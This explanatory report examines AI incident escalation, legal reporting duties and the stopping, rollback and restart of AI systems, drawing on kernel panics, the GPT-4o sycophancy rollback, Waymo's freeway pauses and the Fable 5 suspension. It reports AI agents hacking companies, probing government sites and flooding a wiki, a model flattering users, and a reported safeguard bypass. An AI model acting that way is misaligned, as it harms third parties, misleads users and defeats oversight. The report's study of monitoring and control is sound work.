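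The Moltbook case shows why a score should include potential harm. Researchers got into the database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm scored only 2 or 3, but misuse of the tokens could have raised it to 4 or 5, so the incident qualified as an alert under the near-miss criterion.

A different weakness is that the rules excluded the school-shooting case because AI had not contributed to the shooting, even though the alleged failure was a failure to escalate. According to the allegation, OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, but the company did not alert the authorities.

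Some harms are continuous rather than a series of separate incidents. If hundreds of thousands of users were distressed every week, an alert for widespread harm would never switch off. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring such harms the way financial firms monitor fraud, by escalating when losses rise beyond a set tolerance. Developers would have to agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and then set limits for sudden spikes or sustained increases. CUSUM would suit the sustained increases. But a rule that reacts only to change would not trigger at a steady 500,000 distressed users a week, so it also needs a fixed upper limit.

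This study gives stronger evidence that escalation rules can miss cumulative harm than that the proposed rules work. The same team designed the rules and judged the cases, and others might have judged them differently. All ten cases were notable enough for someone to document, so the study can't show how many false alarms the rules would cause in an ordinary log.

### What the law requires companies to report

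The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

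Draft guidance from the European Commission defines "incident or malfunction" broadly. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the term includes wrong classifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. Many minor anomalies would qualify as malfunctions, but a company has to report them only if they lead to one of the listed outcomes.

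The EU AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems and gives companies 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases. It was due to apply from August 2026, but *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Until then, Article 73 will presumably have little practical effect.

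Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. It requires their providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for AI providers since August 2026 and can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

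Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act never mentions near misses, but the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply, mentions them three times. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks. They must also reassess their safety framework and update their reports on a model if near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. The duty to report to the authorities still covers only serious incidents.

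These definitions can be hard to apply to repeated small anomalies, as an episode in May 2026 shows. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents posted some 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, an open wiki for German-speaking programmers. One stray message is trivial, but 18,000 amount to a takeover of the site. Even so, Hennis argues that the episode does not clearly meet the Act's definition, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report anyway (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026).

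OpenAI did not file a formal report about another episode, the RubyGems incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, and the Commission has not settled the matter. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies, and that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their safety practices in response.

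California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier model developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Apart from its clause on deceptive models, the definition requires actual harm, such as a death or injury after a model's weights are stolen. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident". Gomez and colleagues point out that the law has no provision for adding smaller incidents together. New York's RAISE Act has adopted California's definition.

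Detailed rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers information technology failures, already require European financial firms to combine incidents that share a root cause. The thresholds are also much lower than California's. Gomez and colleagues list more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, effects in at least two EU countries, and losses above €100,000. If the same faulty connection caused a bank's AI assistant to fail several times, the bank might have to report the failures together, even if each was too small to report alone.

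## Stopping, rolling back and restarting an AI system

An escalation rule can end in stopping the system, and Premise 5 is that stopping returns it to a sound state. This is largely true of the Linux kernel's memory. A reboot discards everything the kernel held there, including leaked locks, inflated reference counts and corrupted records, and the kernel builds new locks, counts and records.

A reboot doesn't remove the bug from the code on disk or repair bad data that the kernel has already written to a file. If a particular request caused the oops, the same request can cause another soon after the restart. A reboot does clear the damage in memory, but it also clears the taint flags and the error counter, so an engineer who hasn't saved the log loses the evidence of what went wrong.

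### What each response repairs

An AI system keeps its state in more places than a kernel does, and each response to an anomaly affects only some of them. One common response is a rollback, which replaces a deployed model or configuration with an earlier version.

| Response | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| End the session | Mistakes in the context | Saved notes, changed files, faulty settings and faults in the weights |
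| Restore the agent's memory from a clean copy | False notes saved since the copy | Changed files, faulty settings and faults in the weights |
| Disable a tool | Nothing, but it prevents further errors through that tool | Changes the agent already made with it |
| Roll back a configuration | Faulty instructions, routing or document indexes | Notes and files written under the faulty configuration, and faults in the weights |
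| Roll back to an earlier model | Faults that are new in the later model's weights | Faults the two models share, and everything the later model saved |
| Withdraw the model without a replacement | Nothing, but it prevents further errors by that model | All existing damage, and the faulty weights |
| Retrain the model | Faults in the weights, if the training works | All damage outside the weights |

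None of these responses undoes harm outside the system, such as a bad contract that a customer has already signed. The operator has to address that harm separately, perhaps by sending a correction or telling users which answers were wrong. A log of what each session changed makes that work much easier.

The responses also have to come in the right order. If an operator replaces a faulty model but leaves its false notes in memory, the new model will read them. If the operator cleans the memory while the faulty model is still running, the model can save the same notes again. The safer order is to stop the model from writing to memory, keep a copy of the memory for investigators, clean the memory, and then restart.

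### When restarting works without a diagnosis

Some programs get worse the longer they run, even though nobody changes their code, because they leak memory, accumulate rounding errors or approach the limit of a counter. Engineers call this software aging. In 1995 Yennun Huang and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed restarting such programs on a schedule, before they fail, and named the practice software rejuvenation.

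Aircraft maintenance has a well-known example. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power on their Boeing 787s at regular intervals. The units that controlled the generators contained a counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power. That is how long a signed 32-bit counter lasts if it counts hundredths of a second:

2^31 / (100 × 86,400) ≈ 248.6 days

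Switching the power off set the counter back to zero, which kept the aircraft safe until Boeing could correct the software.

A planned restart helps only if the risk of failure rises with running time. As an invented example, suppose a server's risk of failing on a given day is 0.1% times the number of days since its last restart. An unplanned failure takes it down for an hour, and a planned restart takes it down for one minute. Without planned restarts, the server fails about every 40 days and is down for about nine hours a year. Weekly restarts reduce the total downtime to about two hours. If the risk were constant instead, with the same average of one failure every 40 days, weekly restarts would prevent no failures and would add about 50 minutes of downtime a year.

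The operator can tell from the times of past failures whether the risk rises with running time, even without knowing what is leaking.

A model's weights do not age in this way, so restarting the servers will not make a flattering model more honest. But an agent's context and memory can deteriorate. In the earlier example where each error makes later errors more likely, a 200-step session contains about 26 errors on average, while two 100-step sessions contain about 6 in total. This assumes that the second session inherits nothing harmful and the task can be split without losing anything important.

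LWN commenter farnz distinguishes one-off oopses, such as those caused by a cosmic ray, from oopses that leave part of the kernel broken, so that the same action will fail again. A restart is unnecessary after a one-off oops but useful when part of the kernel is broken.

Restarts can also hide a fault. Twitter had recently lost many of its staff, and another reader, KaiRo, doubted that it still had enough people to find the cause of a problem that a reboot had temporarily fixed. farnz's answer is to monitor restarts and take a server out of service if it reboots too often. An operator of AI agents could count memory restorations in the same way. If an agent's memory needs restoring every week, the source of the false notes is probably still there.

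### Who may stop the kernel

In August 2022 Dave Young, a developer at Red Hat, supported adding a check called PANIC_ON() to the kernel. He argued that the name would remind programmers that a failed check stops the whole machine, so they would use it more carefully. Torvalds (2022) rejected the idea outright in *coding-style.rst*, arguing that whether to stop is "purely about the choice of the person maintaining the machine", not the programmer.

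He based this on how much a stopped machine matters to different owners. Someone with a single laptop or phone loses everything they were doing when it stops, while someone with a million machines can take one offline for analysis and barely notice. The programmer who writes a check cannot know which kind of owner will run the code.

In the kernel's coding guidelines, *coding-style.rst*, Hildenbrand says developers should issue a warning and add recovery code where reasonable. They should reserve BUG, the stricter check that triggers an oops, for major corruption that leaves no way to continue. Owners who set their machines to panic on warnings have chosen to accept more crashes, so developers need not leave out a useful warning to prevent them.

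There is also a technical reason to avoid BUG. Cook (2020), in *docs*, explained that developers had intended it to kill a failing kernel thread safely, but that this had proved too risky because nobody can be sure which locks to release, or in what order. A failed check therefore often destabilised the machine so badly that it could not produce a usable crash report. The deadlocks in the 2012 experiment are consistent with this explanation.

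The kernel does not fully follow the principle. John Hubbard, a developer at Nvidia, counted about 1,000 calls to the panic function in the code. Torvalds replied that developers had apparently never finished removing them, and that they were acceptable mainly for failures during startup. Linux also panics when init dies, whatever the owner prefers. In practice, developers still make the machine stop when they see no way for it to continue, and leave the choice to owners when continuing is possible but risky.

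Operators of large fleets often choose to stop a misbehaving machine. Some LWN readers compared their servers to cattle and a personal laptop to a pet. When a server misbehaves, software moves its work to other machines and restarts the server or sends it for repair. Another reader, jccleaver, objected that this does not suit everyone, because servers that store data develop their own quirks and many organisations have only a few machines of each kind.

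### Many servers, one model

When a fault is confined to one server, an AI company with thousands of servers is in the same position as the fleet operators. If a chip starts corrupting replies, the company can take that server offline and let others handle its requests.

But all the servers running a model use the same weights. If an update makes the model flatter its users, moving a conversation to another server won't help. When the model is at fault, the company is closer to the person with one laptop. The Boeing 787 had the same weakness. If the airline had switched on all four of its main generator control units at the same time, their counters would have overflowed together.

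The best spare is usually an earlier version of the model. It has its own faults but not the new ones, and the company has already seen how it behaves in use. It has to stay ready to run, so a company loses its spare if it deletes the old version or changes its other software to work only with the new one.

A business can also switch to a rival company's model if its software already supports both, but that model may be unavailable too. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, all three services had trouble on 3 September 2026. The providers identified no common cause, so this may have been a coincidence.

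Torvalds's principle that the owner decides is also harder to apply to AI systems. A laptop's owner bears the consequences of a crash and most of the consequences of continuing to run after a fault. An AI company decides for hundreds of millions of users, who may have very different needs. It could leave them some of the choice, for example by letting business customers stay on an earlier version. That would be reasonable for a fault that mainly affects the customer who made the choice, but it is not enough when other people bear the risk, as they do with driverless cars.

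### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on Friday, 25 April 2025. It monitored user feedback and other signals over the next two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began switching users back to an earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

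According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI could replace the model without taking the service away from them. It applied a quick, partial remedy first and a slower, more complete one afterwards, a sequence that matches neither a kernel oops nor a panic.

The rollback removed the faulty weights from service but did not reverse decisions users had made on the model's advice. It also did not change the training process that had produced the fault, so OpenAI set out to revise that process. OpenAI had seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make the flattery worse in some cases, and changing the model does not by itself clear that memory. Users also lost any benefits of the update, which OpenAI had intended to improve the model's use of memory and provide fresher data.

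### Waymo's freeway pauses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has stopped and restarted part of its service several times, so it is a better test of what a stop achieves. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, covers the first part of this history. In April 2026, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars respond to closures.

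On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and addressed the causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In a separate incident on 6 November, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

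On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo paused freeway rides the same day everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars kept working on city streets, and it kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. By 30 November it had recalled all 4,488 of its cars but had no final fix.

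Each pause prevented further incidents on freeways while it lasted, but it did not fix their cause. The changes Waymo made during the pauses were meant to do that, but they were not enough. The June software may have made such incidents rarer, but judging that requires the number of miles driven as well as the incident counts.

Waymo also sensibly limited the pause to one kind of road, much as a kernel kills one process and leaves the others running. This works only for faults confined to the part that stops. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a federal inquiry into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. A freeway pause would do little to prevent these violations, most of which happened after Waymo said it had deployed a remedy.

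### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government order can lead a company to suspend a model. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

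Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. The software developer Willison (2026) had a program that sent Fable 5 a short message every minute, and his access ended at 9:59 pm. He then received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older model that the order did not affect. Anthropic therefore withdrew his access in less than five hours, while OpenAI's rollback took a day. But OpenAI was replacing the model behind an existing service, so its customers did not have to switch models themselves, as Anthropic's did.

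Officials told Anthropic that they had acted after learning of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the technique was narrow and probably worked on competitors' models too. It argued that recalling models by this standard would stop nearly all new releases, and that a government should block a model only through a clear legal process based on technical facts. Anthropic had a financial interest in saying so, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders had little basis for judging the decision.

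The models came back in stages. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic could not separate the people named in the order from everyone else, so the suspension covered far more people than the order named. An operator that may need to stop a model for only one country, tool or kind of task has to build that ability in advance.

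### The cost of stopping too readily

Stopping a system costs its users whatever it was doing for them. A simple rule is to stop if

p × h > c

where p is the probability that the system has a serious fault, h is the harm that such a fault would do each day, and c is the daily cost of stopping. In the earlier invented example, 17% of the updates that made testers uneasy had a serious problem. Suppose such a problem does 20 units of harm a day. Using the previous model instead costs 1 unit a day, and having no model at all costs 10. The expected harm of continuing is about 3.5 units a day, so the company should roll back but should not shut the service down. A rollback is worthwhile whenever p is above 5%, while a shutdown requires p to be above 50%.

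An operator can act on much weaker evidence if a good spare is available or if the pause is limited to the part of the system that seems faulty.

The rule leaves out who bears each risk. Rivers cites Waymo's figure that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If the same is roughly true on freeways, a passenger who switches to a human driver during a pause is at greater risk. The pause benefits the construction workers, who never chose to share the road with a driverless car. Adding the two risks together may still be the best available method, but a company that counts only the risk to its customers would get the wrong answer.

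A sudden stop can also do damage. If an operator ends every session at once because one is faulty, thousands of tasks could be left half-finished, such as an address change that has reached only one of three databases. Unless continuing is dangerous, it is better to accept no new tasks and let the agents finish or undo their current step.

Attackers can exploit a system that stops too easily. In the LWN discussion, esemwy asked whether a limit on oopses would turn every bug into a way to shut down a machine. farnz replied that someone who can trigger oopses at will can already make a machine useless, because processors that hit oopses at the same time must handle them one at a time.

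This reply is less reassuring for AI because one bad session does not normally slow down the others, so an automatic shutdown would give an attacker a new power. The invented service described earlier has 1,000 anomalies on an average day and raises an alert above 1,096. Two hostile sessions of 50 tasks each, with an anomaly in every task, would add 100 anomalies and trigger the alert on an average day. If the alert shut the service down, two sessions out of 20,000 could stop it for everyone. An automatic response should therefore affect only the account or tool involved, and a person should decide whether to stop the whole service.

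People can be slow, however, and the faulty model stayed in use during OpenAI's two days of monitoring. One compromise is to give staff a deadline. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes such a rule, which OpenAI adopted after pausing some of its training in the summer of 2026. Its monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time, a pause begins automatically. A false alarm during training wastes time and computing power, but no customer loses a service. For a public service, a missed deadline might have to trigger a rollback instead of a pause.

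### Deciding when to restart

Whoever stops a system also needs a standard for restarting it. A Linux machine can reboot because restarting repairs it, but if the fault is in an AI model's weights, restarting without fixing them brings the fault back.

OpenAI paused training a second time in September. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Waymo has to demonstrate to the state of California that its corrections are effective, so California's condition does not depend on the company's own confidence.

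Demonstrating this is hard when the fault is rare. Suppose a model makes a certain serious mistake once in every 1,000 tasks, and its developer tests a repair on 100 tasks. Even if the repair did nothing, the model would pass about 90% of the time:

0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

The model would have to complete about 3,000 tasks without a mistake to reduce the chance of passing by luck to 5%. The developer can shorten the test by focusing on situations like those where the model failed before, but the model may then pass because it has learned those particular situations. Waymo's cars missed ramp closures in April, but the company's May incidents involved gaps between cones.
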